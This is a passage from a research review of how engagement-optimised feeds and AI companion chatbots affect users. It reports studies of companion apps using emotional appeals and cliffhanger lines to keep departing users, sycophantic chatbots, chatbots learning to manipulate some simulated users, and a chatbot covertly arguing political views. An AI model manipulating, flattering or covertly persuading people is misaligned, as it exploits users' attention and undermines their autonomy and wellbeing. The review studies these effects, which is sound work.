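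Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement-ranked one. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other political side. It contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side but about as many on the other side. People's stated preferences can therefore include a wish to avoid disagreement, which a service may or may not want to satisfy.

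Nobody used the third feed in daily life, and it drew on only about twenty posts per person. The study is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but it cannot show how people would feel after months of using a feed built on their stated preferences.

Collecting those preferences is also difficult. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) let 15 users of the social network Bluesky describe the feed they wanted in ordinary language, and a language model found and ranked matching posts. Over several weeks, participants discovered new material and filtered out posts they disliked, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. The study had no comparison group.

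At most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few percent of users touched any ranking control apart from the follow button. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default. If Dana's service offers a setting that ends the story by eleven, whether it is on by default may matter more than her ability to change it.

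### Changes that pay off late

A company can also rank by quality, for instance by scoring clickbait lower. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms do this, at least partly because they believe it keeps users in the long run. In several published cases, a short test would have led to the wrong decision. Two of the cases in the table come from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a later report on a similar workshop with 26 experts.

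| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube gave "trashy" and tabloid-style videos a lower rank | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from a test group's ranking | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
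| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People worked harder to refine their searches | People came back less often |

The Bing case shows most clearly how this happens. People had to search more to find what they wanted, so a search engine that counted searches as engagement would have recorded an improvement. They lost confidence in Bing only gradually. Clickbait probably works in a similar way, since each disappointing video still gets a click.

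But such reversals are unusual. Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought reversals are overrepresented in published accounts because they make better stories. Netflix's researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision. Reversals are more common when a company changes its content quality, its prices, or how aggressively it asks a game's players for money. Two months may also be too short to find every reversal, since the results of Facebook's notification test were still changing direction well into its first year.

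Even when an effect keeps its direction, it can take a long time to reach full size. Participants said that a change in ranking typically takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, then

share of the final effect after t months = 1 − 0.5^t

A two-week test would capture a little over a quarter of the effect, and a three-month test about seven eighths. Most companies' experiments last two weeks or less.

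A company can therefore have a long-term goal and still make decisions that work against it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "maximise" something. The whole company has goals such as revenue or daily users. Teams have goals measured against a holdout group over six to twelve months. Managers decide whether to launch a feature after a one- or two-week test, and the ranking formula scores individual items in an instant. If managers had looked only at watch time, they would have rejected YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos at the launch stage, although it served the company's longer-term goals.

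All the later results in the table measure use. They show that a company can eventually lose users because of poor quality, which gives it a commercial reason to avoid the worst content. But they don't show whether the users who stayed were better off.

### Re-ranking three platforms for six months

Independent researchers have tested other objectives without a platform's cooperation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed's posts to the researchers' server before they appeared on the screen. The server returned the feed either unchanged or altered by one of five ranking algorithms. All participants, including the control group, waited the same half second, so the delay could not explain the results.

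The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, and its main aim was to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties. The five algorithms worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material.
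- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones that went against common ideas of what Democrats or Republicans believe.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics the person already followed.

Partisan hostility fell slightly, with the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrinking by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the outcomes that matter more for entertainment. Wellbeing and experiences are in standard deviations, and the last three columns show the change in active minutes per day.

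| Algorithm | Wellbeing | Reported experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | +0.003 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.016 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

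The wellbeing questions asked how often people had recently felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. None of the five algorithms had a detectable effect on the answers. The estimate across all of them was −0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely. The experience questions asked, for example, whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform or seen something that affected them badly. Although the algorithms improved political relations, these answers became slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to people's feeds, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced others that people valued.

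In the paper's headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (roughly 7% of participants' desktop time there) and 0.2 on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The paper presents these figures as averages over all five algorithms, but they are almost identical to its separate results for the two bridging algorithms combined. A simple average of the five algorithms' results gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X, less than half the headline figure.

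Four unrelated changes to X's ranking increased the time people spent there, which suggests that the original ranking was not already keeping them as long as possible. Companies may therefore be able to pursue another goal while losing less engagement than they assume, and on some services none. Engagement is still not a good measure of such a change, because the same algorithm could raise it on one platform and lower it on another.

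The null result for wellbeing also provides little evidence about what would happen if a service tried to improve wellbeing and controlled what a person saw for an hour or two in the evening. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on desktop Facebook, three on X and less than two on Reddit, and the extension could not alter what they saw on their phones. Nobody had designed the algorithms to improve wellbeing.

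### Why wellbeing rarely moves

Companies have had similar results with much larger groups. In Cunningham and colleagues' review, changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. After changing its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interaction, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the new ranking and a group held out of the change for six months. When Instagram hid like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing did not change.

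Effects this small are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual threshold, a researcher needs about

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 requires about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting d = 0.02 requires about 39,000. Large platforms can run such a test, but a startup with a few thousand subscribers cannot, so a finding of "no effect" from a small service would be very weak evidence against effects this small.

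A feed can also have an average effect near zero but a larger effect on a few people, just as the chatbots learned to manipulate only 2% of simulated users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for instance, may harm someone with an eating disorder but not most viewers.

Narrower questions are more sensitive to a change in ranking. One platform advised at the workshop that "a narrow scope works," because reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible but raising general wellbeing is very difficult. If the story generator changed, Dana's answer to a question about whether she went to bed when she meant to would probably change long before her answer to one about her life as a whole.

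### Leaving and setting limits

Removing the feed altogether is a much stronger treatment. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook and found that their reported wellbeing improved. El Malki and colleagues cite other deactivation studies with the same result.

Deactivation removes the ranking algorithm along with friends' posts, news, adverts, arguments and the habit of checking the phone. The improvement could come from the loss of any of these, or from what people do with the time instead. Participants also know they have left, so some may report feeling better because they expect to. These studies are evidence that some people use social media more than is good for them, but they don't show that giving the ranking algorithm a different objective would have fixed the problem.

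Experiments on self-control are closer to Dana's difficulty at ten to eleven. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that people spent substantially less time on social media when they could set limits on their own future use. That is hard to explain if people always watch exactly as much as they want. El Malki and colleagues also describe MyTime, a tool that let people schedule limits for apps they considered a poor use of time. People used those apps 21% less, and their use of apps they valued stayed the same.

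A limit of this kind acts on the decision to continue without changing the content, and it follows the user's own instructions. The result was very different when a platform tried to persuade people to stop by putting the message in the feed itself.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of clips in which twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the clips were under thirty seconds long. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign's effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

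The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and left the rest on the ordinary feed. Luo and colleagues studied 100,000 people from each group. For users in the campaign group, the recommender changed how it scored reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + b

The bonus b made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. Once a user had received one reminder, the bonus stopped. A typical user's feed contained about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one of them.

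Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking. Even so, during the campaign week the whole campaign group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. At the typical 1.8 hours of use a day, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day.

Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and then the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change, as one would expect if the reminders caused the increase.

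Luo and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus. These people's late-night use rose by 93% of the control group's average. That percentage overstates how much they changed, because the average includes the third or so of users who never opened the app at night. Compared with the average for people who did use it at night, the increase is about 60%, which is still large for one short clip.

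#### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the campaign revealed a taste the recommender had missed. If the recommender wrongly predicts that a user won't enjoy celebrity videos, it rarely shows any, so it gets little data to correct the prediction. The bonus broke this cycle by putting a celebrity into the feed. Some users watched the clip with interest. The recommender was still maximising engagement and did not take the message to go to sleep into account, so it showed those users more videos of related kinds.

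Several of the results fit this account. The platform's recommendations changed during the campaign and stayed changed for the next eight weeks, even though the bonus had ended. Games, anime and sport took up more of the feed, while books, cars and current affairs took up less. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, stayed the same.

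The researchers considered other explanations. If the clips had simply been a novelty, the extra viewing should have centred on the clips and ended with them. If the celebrities had persuaded people that staying up was fun, the effect should have faded as people forgot the message. A more serious possibility is that the clips acted as adverts for celebrity content and so changed what people wanted to watch. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

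videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people watched

People who saw the clips became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to how close the category was to celebrity entertainment. If the clips had acted as adverts, the increase should have been largest in the closest categories. Only the platform's choice of what to recommend followed that pattern. This favours the idea that the recommender learned something, although Luo and colleagues accept that the clips might also have made people feel more attached to the app in general.

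Some details fit less well. Celebrity entertainment grew by only 1.5% during the campaign, from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06%, while games grew by 3.9%. If the recommender had detected that users liked celebrities, it should have shown more of them than that. People who stay up late may watch more games and anime anyway, so the late nights could have caused part of the change in the feed rather than resulted from it. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the recommender would learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

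The experiment also lacked a group that received celebrity clips with no mention of sleep, which would have shown whether the message had any effect. The trial is strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use, and reasonable but incomplete evidence that the recommender's learning caused the increase.

The viewing took place between one and five in the morning, but Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or wellbeing. They describe the outcome as a better match between videos and viewers, and people may have enjoyed what they saw more.

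### What carries over to generated entertainment

A generator trained on viewers' reactions could learn from a sleep reminder in the same way. Suppose Dana's detective turns to the camera at 10:50 p.m. and tells her to go to bed. If she watches that moment closely, the system may learn that she likes the detective speaking to her, and write more of it into every scene.

A developer could reduce this risk by leaving reactions to the reminder out of the training data. Comparing a version that learns from those reactions with one that does not would also test Luo and colleagues' explanation directly. But if the system's objective still gives it a higher score when Dana stays, everything else it does to keep her there will counteract any reminder inside the story.

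Slow effects are likely to be at least as important for generated entertainment as for recommended feeds, and harder to predict. Companies can often guess a long-term result from a short test because they have seen many similar changes before. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this may work poorly for a new product or a radical change to an old one. A holdout group is also more complicated when the product is continually trained on new data. To measure the effects of a year of generated drama, a company might have to keep an old version of the generator running, without further training, for everyone in the comparison group.

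Quality ranking will be hard to copy because the service would have to check every episode separately, as with moderation. Platforms also judge a post's quality by how varied its audience is, since posts that appeal to very different people tend to be better. They can't do this for an episode with one viewer, so a service would have to rely on automated judgements or ask Dana.

Other findings may depend on features specific to social media. The clearest gap in Milli and colleagues' study concerned political posts, and Dana's murder mystery in a fishing port gives her little reason to get angry with her neighbours. She also has no like counts to compare with her friends'. Generated drama may avoid those harms, but it lacks the contact with other people that makes some social media worthwhile. The benefits of leaving Facebook are therefore a poor guide to what she would gain or lose by cancelling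 her subscription.

In most feed experiments, both groups choose from the same supply of posts, because creators don't change what they make for a small test. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, creators would adapt, and the eventual effect could be larger. Trials on individuals can also miss changes in how a whole audience divides its attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) reports a simulation, fitted to Italian Twitter data, in which a chronological feed made audiences less separated from one another. A trial that measures each person's attitudes would not detect this change.

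With generated entertainment, the system being tested also makes the content, so a trial would include the change in supply from the first day. Researchers would have to give each group its own copy of the generator. If both groups trained the same copy, what it learned from one group could change what the other saw, and the comparison would understate the effect.

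## Trials and audits of AI companions

Companion apps such as Chai's already do in text what a bespoke drama service would do in video. Their chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant. In trials, people have used such chatbots for weeks and then answered questions about their lives. The experiments on generated stories did not include such questions.

Unlike Dana's crime drama, a companion talks to the user as if it knew and cared about them. Findings that depend on this may not apply to a story she only watches.

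### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults to find out what happens when a chatbot behaves as though it wants a relationship. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model Meta released for anyone to modify. They used pairs of warm and cold replies to train a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in one direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

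A multiplier, λ, sets the strength of the steering. The trials used five values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Users cannot easily override the steering. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models hardly changed, while models given only written instructions changed a great deal.

In the four-week trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that could remember earlier conversations.

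After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first conversation of the month, they found the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation, and ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first conversation to the twentieth, this gives

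19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

which accounts for the whole change. Slightly more than half of it came from people warming to the colder chatbots. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

People found a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, most appealing and liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released between 2023 and 2025. Models became warmer over that time, and the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, not far below the most appealing setting. Developers usually train models on the preferences people express in single conversations. In this trial, the warm versions' advantage was almost three times as large in the first conversation as it was later. A drama service that chose its style from reactions to a first episode could similarly overestimate that style's lasting appeal.

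### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but in addiction people can crave something they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished.

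People who used warm chatbots reported 6 points more separation distress than people who used cold ones. Distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, even as those were losing their appeal. People who had used the warm versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Users of the warm versions, as a group, were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones.

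The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more and wanted it less | 13.8% |
| Liked it less and wanted it more | 23.0% |

The last row describes the pattern that worries researchers who study dependence. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The difference was one in 11, or about nine percentage points, between people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

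The 23% is probably a poor measure of how many people were becoming dependent. A tiny drop in liking counted the same as a large one, and the rise in separation distress came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad about such a loss without being dependent, as many viewers are when a series ends. The difference between the warm and cold versions is better evidence, because everyone went through the same final week.

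Four weeks of conversation with a warm chatbot did not detectably improve people's wellbeing, loneliness or social contact compared with a cold one. On a combined score for mood, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. On a score for loneliness and social contact, it was 0.04, with a margin of about 0.06. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this improvement shrank over the month. Personal topics were more engaging than policy at first, but people who discussed them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

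The trial by Kirk and colleagues can't supply a value for c, the harm done by each unit of temptation in the theory section's search example. It measured something close to value and temptation separately, but the warm versions scored higher on both and left wellbeing unchanged. The attachment may have been harmless and the extra enjoyment too slight to matter, or harm from the attachment may have offset the benefit of the enjoyment. The trial also involved at most ten minutes of use a day, which takes far less time from sleep and friends than an evening of television.

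### What memory added

Giving the chatbot a memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, although they did notice the memory. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had a memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Those with the memory version also saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points, and thought AI seemed more conscious, by 4.5 points. Warmth alone could produce some of the same impression. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version thought it more personalised than those with a cold one did.

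*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result from a trial at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people each talked to one of three chatbots about their relationships. One chatbot knew nothing about them, one had summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a profile from a long questionnaire. People found both personalised versions much more personal, but they did not feel closer to them, find them more useful or say they had confided more. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, so repeated use mattered more than personal information.

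The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster when the chatbot had a memory, although people did not report confiding more. On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to be personal may themselves have put people off.

The two chatbots had a good deal of information about their users, and the users could tell, but they liked these chatbots no better. This matters because the case for bespoke generation usually depends on the assumption that more information about a viewer makes the work more appealing. Similarly, in the experiment with stories written for graduate students, a model given only the reader's history produced the lowest-ranked stories.

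However, neither trial trained the chatbot on the user's reactions. Chai's researchers did learn from reactions, pooled across many users, and conversations became much longer. A system may become compelling mainly by learning what holds people's attention in general, and data about Dana may add little. If so, a rule limiting the personal data a drama service could use would have little effect on viewers' enjoyment and would do little to protect them. Memory may matter more in a long story than in a ten-minute chat about an assigned topic, because the service has to keep track of the plot and could learn which characters Dana cares about.

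### Loneliness, advice and flattery

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether talking to a chatbot does people good. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) summarises earlier work by De Freitas's group, in which companions reduced loneliness, largely because users felt heard. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), people in the UK discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o. Three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but they were no better off than people who had simply chatted with it.

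In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation, and found no overall differences between the groups. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested flattery with chatbots that agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged their views. The users discussed dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship.

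| Trial | Length of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, earlier work | 15 minutes a day for a week | Less loneliness |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | No lasting gain in wellbeing over casual chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | Less satisfaction with social life with a flattering chatbot than with a neutral one |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks, with some people choosing to use it much more than others | No difference between versions in loneliness or dependence |
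| Kirk and colleagues | Five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks | No difference in wellbeing between warm and cold versions |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial used for comparison. Apart from the earlier work by De Freitas's group, each result in the table compares one kind of chatbot conversation with another, so it can't show a benefit or harm common to all the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also randomly assigned some people to use no chatbot, but their finding about social life comes from comparing the flattering version with the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, but they did compare people who used one for a month with people who had a single conversation. Those who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health at the end than the single-conversation group, while those who discussed personal matters had about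 the same. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences could explain this.

A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening or a week without making a difference by the end of the month, as the fading lift in mood suggests. Evidence on longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that people keep talking to a chatbot because they have lost touch with friends.

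The best-known finding from the MIT and OpenAI trial, reported by Fang and colleagues, is that people who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the finding cannot establish which came first or how many minutes of use are safe.

The choice of outcome explains why flattery seemed to do harm when warmth did not. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. General mood and time spent with others did not differ. As in the feed experiments, the difference appeared on a narrow question but not on broader ones. The measure was exploratory, though, and a comparison with the neutral chatbot does not show whether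 people would have been more satisfied with no chatbot.

People who used a neutral version of the chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 for those who used the flattering version. The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, an experiment that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 suggests that a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

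Participants came to feel more understood over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, even though the chatbots had no memory, but less understood over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial. This contradiction is harder to resolve. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants always talked about their own lives and answered questions after every conversation, whereas half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy and all of them answered questions once a week. The trials also used different underlying models. Flattery and warmth overlap too, since making Llama warmer made it much more likely to agree with the user.

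Giving people a choice of styles may not help. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Each trial conversation had only three exchanges, so the result reflects first impressions, which Kirk and colleagues found to be a poor guide to later ones.

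### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The theory section raised the possibility that a system could gradually change what people want without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change political opinions in a similar way. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

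| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change is small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, even though Velez and colleagues had picked the subject for its links to work, money and AI. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the small change, though. After adjusting for it, they estimate an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who did encounter the argument, a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded than the rest, and weekly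 surveys showed no sign of a growing effect.

People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company would lose customers as a result, but the trial could not show how many because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

This is good evidence that small nudges do not simply add up, and it weakens the idea that a system with someone's daily attention can easily lead them anywhere. But Dana's drama service would have some advantages over this chatbot. It would control every scene instead of waiting for an opening, and training could show it which approaches work, whereas Velez and colleagues relied on one fixed set of instructions. It would also have little need to argue with her, because the profitable change would be a stronger taste for what she already watches. The companion trials recorded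 a similar shift from repeated use of something people liked. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were more interested in future AI companionship, but a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

### When the user says goodbye

Trials show how a chatbot can affect people when it follows researchers' instructions, while audits examine how commercial apps behave. In one audit, De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave, the same point at which Dana's service must either solve the murder or leave it unsolved. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people then judged whether each reply to the goodbye used an emotional appeal to keep the user there.

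| App | Share of goodbyes that met with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, so a chatbot can be friendly without doing this.

De Freitas and colleagues describe the appeals as tactics that companies use to keep people in the app, but the audit cannot establish why a character produced them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character described as a possessive boyfriend may cling because of that description. Chai is known to have selected replies that prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of appeals among the five apps. Optimizing for engagement therefore does not necessarily produce pleading, and could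 just as well produce replies that users find hard to stop answering.

The researchers next tested whether the appeals work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with a polite farewell or one of five appeals, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

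| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in the story | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

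Every appeal made people stay longer. Of those who replied to one, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite or telling the chatbot off. The most effective appeal was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It worked by making people curious. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got this appeal were 15 to 18 points more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did. The appeal worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

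This is another case of wanting without extra liking, on a scale of seconds. It also suggests that companies may not correct themselves. People who read about a chatbot that grabbed the user's arm or pleaded said they would be more likely to quit, so a company that tracked retention would have a reason to remove those replies. It would not have the same reason to remove the hint of one more thing, which kept people longest and did not make them more inclined to quit.

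The experiment shows that a single well-timed line can delay someone's leaving, but the extra time averaged less than a minute and a half. Most participants had no real reason to leave, since the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone needs to go, for example because they have to get up early.

### Levels, daily tasks and slot machines

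Features around the conversation can also keep people coming back to an app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script in each app, first as a new user, then without paying and finally as a subscriber. Others annotated recordings of these sessions for dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense by distorting choices or information, intentionally or not.

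They found such patterns in all five apps. Misleading, hidden or delayed information alone accounted for 87 instances. The apps took their reward schemes from mobile games. Linky sets new tasks each day and has a game centre with slot machines, and several of the apps use levels. HiWaifu shows a full-screen video advert whenever the user opens a chat, and suggests similar characters when the user closes the chat. Replika keeps a diary for its character, which gives the impression that the character went on living while the app was closed.

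Nomi has no games, levels or shops, so a companion app can attract a large audience without them. Rauh and colleagues recorded what the apps contain but did not measure its effect on users, so their audit can't be used to work out how much of the apps' use comes from these features. A company's aim also can't be inferred from its reward scheme. Flourish, the app that never tried to stop anyone leaving, also gives its users badges and streaks, according to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). A streak for checking in on one's mood may support a habit the user wants, but if Dana's service gave her a streak for watching every night, an evening off would feel like a loss.

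### What needs a simulated relationship

Some of this evidence applies to entertainment with little change. Hinting at one more thing is a kind of cliffhanger, and it worked on people who had used the chatbot for only five minutes. Television writers have long used cliffhangers, but every viewer gets the same one at the end of an episode. A generator could add one when Dana reaches for the remote, and another if she reaches for it again.

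The appeal of a style of drama probably fades, as it did with warm chatbots, since people tire of most styles. But Kirk and colleagues kept each person's chatbot at the same setting for the whole month. A service that learns from reactions could change its style whenever Dana's interest dropped, so both the appeal and her desire to keep watching might last longer than in the trial.

Guilt at leaving, the sense of being understood and the comparison with real friends all depend on a character that seems to know the user. Dana is unlikely to stay up out of pity for a detective who has never spoken to her. The findings become relevant if she enters the story. She could play the lead in Google's proposed My Channel, and characters in Fortnite already answer individual players. A detective who asks about her day, takes her side against her sister and is hurt when she switches off would be a companion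 in a story, and the results on flattery and farewells would apply.

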